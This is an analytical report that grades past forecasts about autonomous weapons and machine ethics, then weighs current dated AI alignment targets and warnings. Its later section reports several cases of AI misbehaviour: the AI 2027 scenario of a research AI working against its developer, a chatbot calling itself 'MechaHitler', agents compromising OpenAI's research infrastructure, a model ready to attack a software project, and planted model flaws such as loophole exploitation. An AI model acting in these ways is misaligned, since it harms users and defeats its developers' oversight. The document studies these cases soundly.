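| Navy and Marine programs fall far short of Congress's goals | O'Rourke, 2006 | 4 and 9 | Forecast | Fielding | True by the date |
| "Thinking" drones may one day attack air defenses | Weatherington, 2007 | None | Forecast | None stated | Too vague to score |
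| A modular, more autonomous drone follows the Reaper | US Air Force, 2009 | 11 | Target | Fielding | False |
| Aircraft can make lawful combat decisions without human input | US Air Force, 2009 | 38 | Forecast | Demonstration | Not yet due |
| One pilot supervises many drones, and people still decide on strikes | Baker, 2016 | None | Forecast | None stated | Too vague to score |
| His group will develop its design in test scenarios | Arkin, 2007 | 2 | Forecast | Demonstration | True by the date |
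| Nobody will use the results in the near future | Arkin, about 2009 | 10* | Forecast | Fielding | True by the date |
| Autonomous robots will be used in war | Arkin, 2007–2010 | None | Forecast | Fielding | Partly true |
| Robots can combine more information, faster, before firing | Arkin, 2007–2010 | None | Forecast | Demonstration | Partly true |
| Robots could monitor soldiers and report violations | Arkin, 2007–2010 | None | Forecast | Demonstration | Not yet due |
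| Robots can obey the laws of war better than soldiers | Arkin, 2007–2010 | None | Forecast | Demonstration | Not yet due |
| No system can tell fighters from civilians in close contact | Sharkey, 2008 | 0 | Impossibility | Demonstration | True by the date |
| Robots in war will be unable to do so for 25 years | Sharkey, 2008 | 25 | Impossibility | Fielding | Not yet due |
| Telling friend from foe is at least 50 years away | Sharkey, 2009 | 50 | Impossibility | Demonstration | Not yet due* |
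| No software can make a robot proportional | Sharkey, 2009 | 0 | Impossibility | Demonstration | True by the date |
| Proportionality requires human judgment | Sharkey, 2009 | None | Impossibility | Demonstration | Not yet due |
| Robots mostly cannot tell weapons from other objects | Sharkey, 2012 | None | Impossibility | Demonstration | Partly true |
| Matching humans "may be" intractable | Sharkey, 2012 | None | Impossibility | Demonstration | Too vague to score |
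| Robots still cannot tell humans from vehicles | Sharkey, about 2013 | 0 | Impossibility | Demonstration | False* |
| Autonomous weapons will be available within the decade | Sharkey, 2013 | 10 | Forecast | Offered for use | True by the date* |
| The technology for responsible autonomous robots is "near" | Lin and colleagues, 2008 | None | Forecast | None stated | Too vague to score |
| A hybrid of rules and learning is the best route to ethical robots | Lin and colleagues, 2008 | None | Forecast | Fielding | Partly true |
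| Narrow military robots with basic rules come before general ones | Lin and colleagues, 2008 | None | Forecast | Fielding | Partly true |
| Machine learning stays "quite rudimentary" for now | Lin and colleagues, 2008 | 3* | Forecast | Demonstration | True by the date |
| Moral decision-making "will proceed slowly" | Lin and colleagues, 2008 | None | Forecast | None stated | Too vague to score |
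| Systems that learn will not explain their choices | Lin and colleagues, 2008 | None | Impossibility | Demonstration | Partly true |
| Officers could rely on a robot with built-in virtues | Lin and colleagues, 2008 | None | Forecast | Fielding | Not yet due |
| A computer without human oversight causes a catastrophe | Wallach and Allen, 2008 | 5* | Forecast | One event with mass deaths | True but later* |
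| Fully autonomous weapons could be developed | Human Rights Watch, 2012 | 20–30 | Forecast | Demonstration | True by the date* |
| They would be unable to comply with the laws of war | Human Rights Watch, 2012 | None | Impossibility | Demonstration | Not yet due |
| Deployment is feasible within "years, not decades" | Open letter, 2015 | Under 20 | Forecast | Demonstration | True by the date* |
| A global arms race follows | Open letter, 2015 | None | Warning | Fielding by rivals | Partly true |
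| The weapons become cheap and ubiquitous | Open letter, 2015 | None | Warning | Wide use | Partly true |
| They reach black markets and terrorists | Open letter, 2015 | None | Warning | One documented case | Not yet due |
| They are ideal for assassination and ethnic killing | Open letter, 2015 | None | Warning | None stated | Too vague to score |
| Terrorists commit mass killings with micro-drones | *Slaughterbots*, 2017 | None | Warning | One such attack | Not yet due |

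The sample is small and favors famous statements. The 48 predictions come from only 15 sources, and Sharkey, Arkin, and Lin and colleagues made 22 of them. What counts as one prediction is also arbitrary. A scorer who split the Wingman prediction into speed, navigation and the ability to recognize friendly vehicles could turn one false verdict into three. Percentages from the table therefore describe only these statements, not how often such predictions come true in general.

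### Counts by kind and by group

| Kind | True by the date | True but later | Partly true | False | Not yet due | Too vague | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 29 |
| Target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Warning | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Impossibility claim | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| All | 12 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 48 |

The forces missed every target that was clear enough to score. The two statements from the 2005 roadmap are arguably targets too, but they count as forecasts here because Dyke Weatherington, the Pentagon official who presented the roadmap, said it did not direct "anybody to do anything", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

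The next table gives the result for each group under three standards. Under the stricter count, only fielding is enough, except for Arkin's promise to run tests, and claims about a weapon from its maker or other interested parties do not count as evidence. The 737 MAX crashes also do not count as a case of a computer acting without oversight, since the pilots could in principle have intervened. Under the looser count, a demonstration is enough, and claims from interested parties count as evidence.

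| Group and standard | True by the date | True but later | Partly true | False | Not yet due | Too vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress and military, main | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Congress and military, stricter | 4 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Congress and military, looser | 5 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Researchers, main | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Researchers, stricter | 5 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
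| Researchers, looser | 8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Campaigners, main | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Campaigners, stricter | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Campaigners, looser | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| All, main | 12 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| All, stricter | 9 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| All, looser | 16 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 7 |

Congress and the military have the most false verdicts under all three standards. The campaigners lose both of their true verdicts under the stricter count, because those verdicts depend on manufacturers' claims about the Kargu-2 and the Saker Scout. The campaigners have no false verdicts, but this is weak evidence of skill because six of their eight predictions had no date.

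A looser standard raises some scores and lowers others. Under it, the forecast about fighters counts as true because of a Reaper's 2017 test against a target drone. But the Army Science Board's caution about autonomous vehicles counts as false, because five driverless vehicles finished a desert race in October 2005.

Twenty-two predictions had a date and are now settled. Eight of these said that something would not happen or that machines could not do something. Seven of the eight were right, although two only described the machines of their day. The other 14 said that something would happen. Five came true on time, two came true late, one was partly true and six were false. Three of the five successes depend on manufacturers' claims. The other two are the forecast that America's enemies would use drones and Arkin's promise that his group would test its design.

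### Slow institutions and the planning fallacy

Forecasters often expected armed forces to adopt new machines too early. Congress's two targets, like the predictions of a drone that would do a fighter's work and of a successor to the Reaper, required a service to buy new machines and put them into regular use. CSBA's *Drones Will Change War—and More*, a 2014 article from *The Economist*, reported that the Pentagon had asked for a third less money for unmanned systems than the year before, and that many officers were uneasy about delegating killing to robots.

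Weapons programs are also generally slow. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in July 2026 that major programs took more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and it saw the persistent delays as a sign of "overly optimistic time frames". Congress allowed ten years for its unmanned strike aircraft, but a program that began the day the target became law and took 12 years would have delivered in late 2012.

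Slow adoption explains the Wingman and the Hunter-Killer less well. The National Research Council committee found in 2002 that machines could not reliably detect obstacles, especially "negative" ones such as ditches, and had almost no ability to assess a situation. Two Army laboratories began a much simpler project, also called Wingman, in 2014. They put a remotely controlled weapon on a robotic Humvee to see whether it could pass the gunnery course that crews take. The vehicle was still in development in January 2018 (Udvare, *Wingman is first step toward weaponized robotics*, 2018).

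Institutions can also move fast when they are losing soldiers. Ukraine built a drone industry within about three years of the full-scale invasion. Armies at peace were slower to learn from Ukraine's experience. *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete* (Smith, 2026) quotes a report on a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025, in which about ten Ukrainians with drones "destroyed" 17 armored vehicles in half a day.

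Psychologists have studied a similar optimism in individuals. The planning fallacy is people's belief that their own project will go to plan, even though they know that most similar projects ran late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) asked 37 Canadian students when they would hand in their theses. Their best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5 days, 64% longer. Fewer than a third met their own estimate. Even when asked to assume that everything went as badly as it could, they predicted an average of 48.6 days.

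The students were nevertheless good at predicting who would take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between estimated and actual times. The National Research Council committee was also right that the simpler robots would come first. If its time horizons are lengthened by the students' 64%, the Donkey would have been due in about 2013 and the Wingman in about 2023. On a generous reading, the Donkey arrived earlier than that, but the Wingman has not arrived. The students' average also leaves out four people who had not finished two semesters later. They are the closest parallel to the Army's programs, many of which were cancelled rather than delivered late.

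In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues found that observers overestimated how long other people would take. The experts Human Rights Watch cited fit this pattern. They expected autonomous weapons in 20 to 30 years, but according to manufacturers, the weapons existed within 11. O'Rourke also fits, as an outsider who was correctly pessimistic about the Navy and Marine programs. Arkin is a counterexample, because he predicted that his own group would take two years and it finished on time.

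Working in a group doesn't seem to make forecasts less optimistic. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) describes two studies in which business students made even more optimistic estimates together than alone. Committees wrote most of the military forecasts in the table, but these include the Army Science Board's cautious and correct one.

### The same jobs done by different machines

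Forecasters were often right that machines would take over a job but wrong about which machines. Congress wanted robotic combat vehicles, and the Army got small bomb-disposal robots. The National Research Council committee expected supply robots to find their own way, but in Ukraine people usually drive them. Interceptor drones that ram their targets now do part of a fighter jet's work, though they don't resemble one. In machine ethics, few people expected software to learn about morality mainly from text.

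Ukraine's most important weapon, the attack drone, is also much cheaper than the aircraft in the Pentagon's roadmaps. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company sells drone software, told Smith that an attack drone costs about $400 and an artillery shell about $4,000. The military analyst Michael Kofman, quoted by Asia Times, describes a zone 20 to 25 kilometers deep in which drones and artillery together hit almost anything that moves. He adds that most Ukrainian units now have ground robots and that artillery still matters, especially when fog, wind or rain keeps drones from flying well.

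Some people did foresee cheap weapons. An article published by the US National Defense University in December 2016 argued that "smart, small, and cheap weapons" might be the most important change in warfare, because they would give small states and armed groups abilities that only major powers had possessed (NDU Press, 2016). The 2015 open letter made a similar point. But both expected the cheap weapons to be autonomous, and human pilots flew most of the cheap drones used in Ukraine.

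### People stayed in the decision but did less of it

An essay from the Hoover Institution called autonomy "the logical endpoint of a century of technological progress" and argued that taking people out of the loop was attractive because it made them safer. But remote control can also keep people out of danger, without letting the machine choose targets. The essay treats removing people from the battlefield and removing them from the decision as a single step, though the record suggests they are separate steps.

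When the target was a vehicle or a person, software mostly reduced the human role without eliminating it. A drone pilot with terminal guidance marks a target, and a computer flies the last few hundred meters. Officers using Maven choose from a list of targets that software has ranked. Some officers said a person spent about 20 seconds on each name that Lavender produced. None of the 48 predictions describes this outcome exactly. Baker's comes closest, but he wrote about pilots supervising drones, not officers approving lists.

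Two facts count against calling this a general error. Machines were already making the decision when the targets were incoming missiles or radars, and many military planners never expected machines to replace people entirely. One Department of Defense roadmap called collaboration between humans and machines "the ultimate objective".

The predictions that people would no longer decide on strikes may also prove early rather than wrong, if drones like the one Azhnyuk describes become common. He says a soldier uses a smartphone to send the drone toward an area, where it finds the enemy, bombs them and flies home. Azhnyuk's company has an interest in making such claims, and according to CSIS, people still decide on typical strikes.

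### Round numbers

Of the 14 dated predictions from Congress, the military and their advisers, 11 are for a year ending in 0 or 5, or for a period that ends in such a year. If every final digit were equally likely, we would expect about three. The 11 are not independent, since O'Rourke used Congress's dates and several planners worked toward the same Army program. One of the three exceptions, 2047, is the Air Force's 100th anniversary.

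Round numbers are a sign of imprecision, but rounding can't have caused the large errors. Rounding to the nearest multiple of five moves a date by two years at most, and the Wingman is already 11 years late.

Forecasts about AI itself show a related pattern. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) studied 95 predictions of when machines would match human intelligence, reducing each to a single year and using the midpoint when someone gave a range. In that sample, 21 of 62 predictions by experts (34%) and 13 of 33 by non-experts (39%) lay 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too far off to embarrass them during their career. The paper also tested the idea that people expect AI to arrive just before they die, but only 12 of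 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) comparison of experts with non-experts was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the error to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so people such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake because the data were public.

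Armstrong then counted the predictions again by occupation. Of the predictions by researchers working on general AI, 54% gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Predictions by some groups therefore still cluster in that range, but the claim that expertise makes no difference does not hold. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, which left 65 predictions. For predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 among researchers on general AI and 2051 among other AI researchers.

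Under Armstrong and Sotala's midpoint rule, six of the 26 dated predictions about autonomous weapons and machine ethics (23%) gave dates 16 to 25 years ahead. This share is smaller than the one Armstrong and Sotala found, which is unsurprising because many of the military dates came from particular programs and were much closer.

### Missing dates

Of the 48 predictions, 22 have no usable date, and none of those was scored true or false. Eight are partly true, seven are not yet due and seven are too vague to score. All 19 predictions scored true or false had dates, though two of those dates came from loose wording such as "near future".

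Official documents were often vague too. The Department of Defense set broad goals in its roadmap for 2007 to 2032 and left the methods and metrics for measuring progress to later editions. The programmer Dan Luu, who graded several famous futurists, found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score and most of Gerard O'Neill's too far in the future.

Some dated predictions can't be scored yet, because four are not yet due and nobody can confirm Sharkey's 50-year estimate until 2059. An undated claim can still be proved wrong. For example, one machine that reliably told fighters from civilians would refute Human Rights Watch's claim that none could comply with the law.

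### Forecasters' interests

Many of the predictions helped their authors' causes. Sharkey expected autonomous weapons to arrive soon and to be able to recognize civilians only much later, both of which supported a ban. Arkin expected robots to become more lawful than soldiers, which supported more research. Campaigners gave short timelines. Kresa, whose company built unmanned aircraft, found Congress's targets reasonable.

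AI Impacts found evidence of a similar bias in forecasts of human-level AI. People who volunteered a public prediction gave dates roughly ten years earlier than survey respondents from similar groups. The gap varied between surveys and sometimes disappeared, but we would expect it if people with the most exciting views were the most likely to publish them.

Some forecasters made predictions that went against their apparent interests. Several members of the cautious Army Science Board panel worked for arms makers, and Arkin predicted that nobody would soon use his results. Weatherington insisted that the 2005 roadmap was "not a budget document", though later editions did argue for regular funding. After the fact, it is easy to find an interest behind almost any prediction. If the Army Science Board panel had been optimistic, its members' ties to arms makers would have seemed enough to explain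 it. An interest is therefore a good reason to check a prediction but a poor guide to whether it is right. Sharkey's short timeline for the weapons, for example, probably held up, while his doubts that machines could recognize ordinary objects did not.

### Forecasters who score themselves

People also have an interest in how their old predictions look. Kurzweil later counted as correct 127 of 147 predictions (86%) about 2009 from his 1999 book. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, 42% of the ratings given by nine volunteers were true or weakly true, compared with only 30% for a second group. Slashdot reports that other assessors later rated 24% of his predictions for 2019 true or weakly true. The two groups that graded the 2009 predictions differed by 12 percentage points, so outside scoring is inexact too, and the verdicts in the table above probably contain errors of a similar size.

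The economist and blogger Noah Smith predicted in a Quartz article, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, that within a couple of decades drones would get "the tools to take on human opponents all by themselves". In a November 2025 article carried by Asia Times, he said the prediction had been "utterly vindicated".

Smith dated the original to 2013, but it was probably from early 2014. First Things' *The New Gunpowder* (2014) discussed his argument on March 17 of that year, and a bibliography gives 2014 for a companion piece, Smith (2014), in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*. The date barely affects the verdict, since a couple of decades would run to about 2034.

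His evidence is a larger problem. He pointed out that drones dominate the battlefield in Ukraine, but the same article says that they are "still piloted by humans". In the original he had excluded such aircraft as "just remote-control weapons", so their success does not confirm a forecast about drones that fight by themselves. The extract he reprinted also stops just before the original's prediction that cheap robot blimps would bomb bunkers from high altitude, and no such blimps have appeared.

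In May 2026 Smith wrote that his imagination had "mostly become reality", and that only AI that could direct many drones together was still missing. He said AI often selected the targets, but his detailed account came from Azhnyuk. He also wrote that Ukraine was using about 60,000 attack drones a day, which would come to 22 million a year, but Azhnyuk put the previous year's production at four million. Both figures could be right only if production had risen very quickly or the daily figure was a short peak.

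By the standard applied to Human Rights Watch and the open letter, Smith's forecast is true by the date if the makers of the Kargu-2 and the Saker Scout are telling the truth. Otherwise, it is not yet due. He deserves credit for seeing that drones would threaten infantry when, by his account, critics told him that jamming would stop them, but that was a different and easier prediction than his forecast about autonomy.

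## What the record implies for current forecasts about AI alignment

Companies and researchers now publish dated predictions about AI alignment, meaning whether AI systems will reliably do what their developers and users intend, and how they will go wrong if they don't. Nearly all of the dates are still in the future, so nobody can score those predictions yet. But the errors that recurred in forecasts about autonomous weapons and machine ethics suggest where each current prediction is weak.

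### Seven dated statements

OpenAI set the most ambitious target. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), it announced a team that would try to solve the "core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years, by July 2027. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, and was optimistic but did not guarantee success. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it did not yet know a safe route to aligned "full RSI", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

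In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a target and a forecast for interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. Anthropic's target was that interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei's forecast, on which he said he would bet strongly, was that within 5 to 10 years it would be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a post prompted by his essay, comes close to an impossibility claim and has no date in its title. The disagreement resembles the one between Arkin and Sharkey, and one clear success would settle it in Amodei's favor.

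OpenAI set two more dates in a livestream in October 2025. According to *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025), the company wanted an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028. The later date was March 2028, and The Information described the two dates as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI calls them goals, and since it is building the systems itself, this report counts them as targets. They are about capability, but they matter for alignment because the 2023 plan was to build an automated alignment researcher and have it do much of the alignment work.

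In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal by its own measurements. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A full researcher could also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

The best-known warning is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional company. According to a summary in the newsletter *AISN 51*, the company has an AI that is better at research than any human by September 2027, and discovers late that year that the system is working against it. The story then splits into two endings, and the company carries on in one and slows down in the other. Because the misalignment occurs in both, a scorer can treat it like a forecast, although Kokotajlo and colleagues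 offered the scenario as plausible rather than certain.

One of the scenario's smaller predictions about alignment was that by late 2025 AI systems in everyday use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, calls this a potential counterexample. They were unsure how much it should count, because users had prompted some of the behavior and the prediction excluded incidents that users deliberately provoked.

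The last statement comes from a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave 70%, and the public 35%. The event could involve misuse as well as misalignment. An asterisk marks a verdict that depends on an interested party's word.

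| Statement | Made by | Date named | Kind | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The core technical problems of aligning superintelligence are solved | OpenAI, 2023 | July 2027 | Target | Not yet due |
| Interpretability reliably detects most problems in a model | Amodei, 2025 | 2027 | Target | Not yet due |
| Interpretability reliably diagnoses even very advanced AI | Amodei, 2025 | 2030–2035 | Forecast | Not yet due |
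| An AI system works as a research intern | OpenAI, 2025 | September 2026 | Target | True by the date* |
| An AI system works as a full AI researcher | OpenAI, 2025 | March 2028 | Target | Not yet due |
| A superhuman AI researcher turns out to be working against its developer | Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Late 2027 | Warning | Not yet due |
| An AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | Expert panel, 2026 | 2050 | Forecast | Not yet due |

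### How accurate AI forecasters have been

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity and related trends. When it published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The participants had badly underestimated AI progress. On four questions about three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely.

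The same people overestimated progress in physical technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but machines removed only 0.01 million. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap between information and physical technologies in military forecasts.

An earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus supports the same conclusion. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analyzed the 69 questions, out of 111, that had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. About 70% of the final predictions were better than a maximally uncertain guess, but the average score was far below the site's usual level.

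AI progress has sometimes fallen short of forecasts. Respondents to a survey about 2025 expected the best model to score 88% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year. It scored 81%, according to the AI Futures Project, which analyzed the survey with others in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. But the respondents underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue, predicting about half of what they earned.

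Forecasts for 2026 look too cautious again. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The research group METR measured 3.1 hours on May 8, while the survey was still open.

These results are little help in deciding whose forecasts of alignment to believe. Neither tournament's published results cover alignment, and in the 2022 tournament participants' accuracy on short-term questions barely correlated with how dangerous they thought AI was. Individual forecasters in that tournament also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit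 such formulas. Alignment has no agreed measure whose trend a forecaster could extend.

### Which way each error would push

People usually predict that their own projects will finish too early, and four of the seven statements are targets that companies set for themselves. If this error affects the three that are still open, they will come true late or not at all. There is a hint of it in Amodei's essay, where his goal for 2027 falls more than two years before the start of the period in which he would bet on a similar result. The scenario shows a comparable gap. It places an AI coder better than any human in March 2027, but Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, had a median date of 2030.

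Anthropic's smaller safety targets have a mixed record so far. The company keeps a public list of dated goals and logs every change, so outsiders can still score the original dates (Anthropic, 2026). It moved the first phase of one research project from May 15 to September 30, 2026, and said it had decided to put the staff and money into another goal. But according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it completed a program of attacks on its own safeguards on October 6, almost three months early. That goal concerned misuse more than alignment, and Anthropic itself judged it complete.

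A sponsor can also drop a project, as the Pentagon did with Future Combat Systems. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team less than a year after announcing it, though the company still works on alignment. If July 2027 passes without a solution, the miss will partly reflect the company's change in priorities, so it will be weak evidence about how hard the problem is.

Slow adoption would make the panel's forecast of a major accident too early. Panelists most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Power companies and hospitals may take years to rely on AI, which would delay accidents there. Attackers don't need anyone's approval to adopt a tool, so the forecast about cyberattacks would hardly change.

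A different technology from the one predicted might achieve a forecast's purpose. Researchers may find most of a model's problems by testing its behavior or reading its written reasoning, and people directing many narrow AI agents could make progress on alignment without a full automated researcher. In either case, the forecast would be false as worded, but its purpose would be partly achieved. The warning in *AI 2027* could also be false as worded even if serious harm occurred, because the harm might come from many ordinary agents instead of one superhuman researcher.

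The weapons forecasters also failed to foresee that people would still take part in decisions but do less of the work. If OpenAI's March 2028 target is only partly met, this is the most likely way it will happen. OpenAI reported that in the first half of 2026, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still chose which ideas to pursue. By 2028, a system might propose its own research questions while a researcher picks from the list, much as officers pick from Maven's list.

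All seven statements give dates, and only two use years ending in 0 or 5. Their thresholds are much less precise than their dates. The statements don't define "most model problems" or a full researcher, so the people who set the target can count partial success as success, which makes a forecast look true too early. AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, now uses a measure with a different defect. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. No company is likely to face that choice, so the date will always be an estimate.

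AI companies have a reason to predict alignment too soon, and people who want stricter rules have a reason to predict failures too soon. OpenAI's 2023 announcement was also a job advertisement, and it would have attracted fewer applicants if it had called the problem hopeless. Amodei used the race between interpretability and more powerful AI to argue for export controls on chips. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, and three of his co-authors on the scenario have proposed domestic AI regulation, as AI Futures Project notes. As with Sharkey's forecasts, these interests don't show who is right.

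Self-scoring would make any of these forecasts look better than it was, and OpenAI's verdict on its intern is the clearest case. Self-scorers can be strict, though. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, made 69 forecasts between 2018 and 2025, and by its own count 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong.

AI Futures Project has also published unflattering grades for its scenario *AI 2027*. In February 2026 it estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure is an average across categories of prediction. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, largely because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90%.

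An independent grader reached a broadly similar result in April. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, but only 14 of those were confirmed. It rated 13 of the other 26 as "emerging". Under the six verdicts used here, some of those 13 would be partly true and the rest not yet due.

In August, Lifland and colleagues also changed their forecasts to describe what will happen if AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it. This makes the forecasts clearer about technology but harder to score, because if governments do slow progress and the dates pass, the forecasters can say that their condition was not met. The National Research Council's dates for robots had the same problem, because the Council assumed that the Army would pay for the work.

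### One forecast rewritten

Amodei's goal for 2027 is a good one to rewrite because Anthropic has already run a small version of the necessary test. Amodei describes an experiment in which one team deliberately put a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools.

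The original wording leaves at least four things open. "By 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of the year. "Reliably" has no number attached. Nobody can tell whether a tool finds "most" problems without knowing how many a model has. And Amodei did not say whether interpretability must find them alone or may work alongside other methods. A version that outsiders could settle might read:

> By December 31, 2027, the UK AI Security Institute will publish a test of a leading Anthropic model released that year. An outside team will plant one flaw in each of 40 copies of the model and leave 20 unchanged. Three groups of investigators, working separately and using only interpretability tools, will examine all 60 copies. In at least 21 of the 40 altered copies, all three groups will identify the flaw. No group will judge more than two of the unchanged copies to be altered.

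Because the flaws are planted, their number is known. "Most" has its ordinary meaning of more than half, so at least 21 of 40. Requiring all three groups to succeed is one way to define "reliably". The limit on false alarms stops a group from doing well by calling every copy flawed. A stricter reader could raise the numbers, but would have to do so before the test.

The rewritten version should also count as missed if the institute publishes no such test, because otherwise Anthropic could avoid a bad result by withholding the model. That rule is fair for a target, which its author can act to meet, but would be harsh on an outside forecaster. A forecaster should also state a probability, so that a miss counts less against someone who said 30% than against someone who said 90%.

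Passing the test would still leave some doubt, because planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. For example, Claude Mythos 5's readiness to attack a real software project became clear only during a long task. The organizers could plant flaws of that type, but only those they already knew about.

Naming the source in advance matters because the choice of source can change whether a forecast is scored as right or wrong. The expert panel also forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gave this a 2% chance by 2027. He noticed that the question relied on the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication before it recognizes a solution.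 A solution published in 2026 would come too late to count, even if mathematicians accepted it at once.

The wording of the event can matter just as much. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the models had already been released. The phrase "AI-driven" creates a similar problem in the forecast about deaths. In another strike like the one on the school in Minab, software would have recommended the target and people would have approved it, so scorers could reasonably disagree about whether AI drove the strike.

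The measure used to check a forecast can also stop working before the forecast's date. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements are unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, because the current set of tasks is too easy. A forecast that models will handle month-long tasks by 2028 could therefore become impossible to check, just as the share of unmanned ground vehicles did when the Army's program ended.

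Asking a panel to vote avoids that problem, but the forecasts then mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. The institute, for example, asks when most panelists will agree that human-level AI exists. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* made the same objection to another of the panel's questions. The survey team corrected its description of that question but maintained that its major findings were unaffected. OpenAI's 2023 target depends on an even less clearly defined vote. According to a footnote in the announcement, a solution must convince "the machine learning and safety community", but the footnote doesn't specify who belongs to that community or how anyone would ask them.

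### How far the comparison with weapons holds

Armed forces took up new machines later than forecasters expected, but this is weak evidence about how soon AI companies will use new models. Weapons usually reach soldiers after years of budgets, tests and legal reviews, while a company can release an AI model to millions of people in a day. AI companies also adopt their own tools quickly. Before June 2026, AI agents at OpenAI ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By the middle of August, the agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI.

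Safety problems can delay AI, but the known delays so far have been short. In July 2026 OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it further restricted work on its Astra models, and the computing power used for their tracked training fell by another 59% in a week. Researchers offset about 85% of that drop by shifting computing power to other models. By contrast, when the Pentagon ended Future Combat Systems, the Army lost its only way to get the vehicles Congress wanted.

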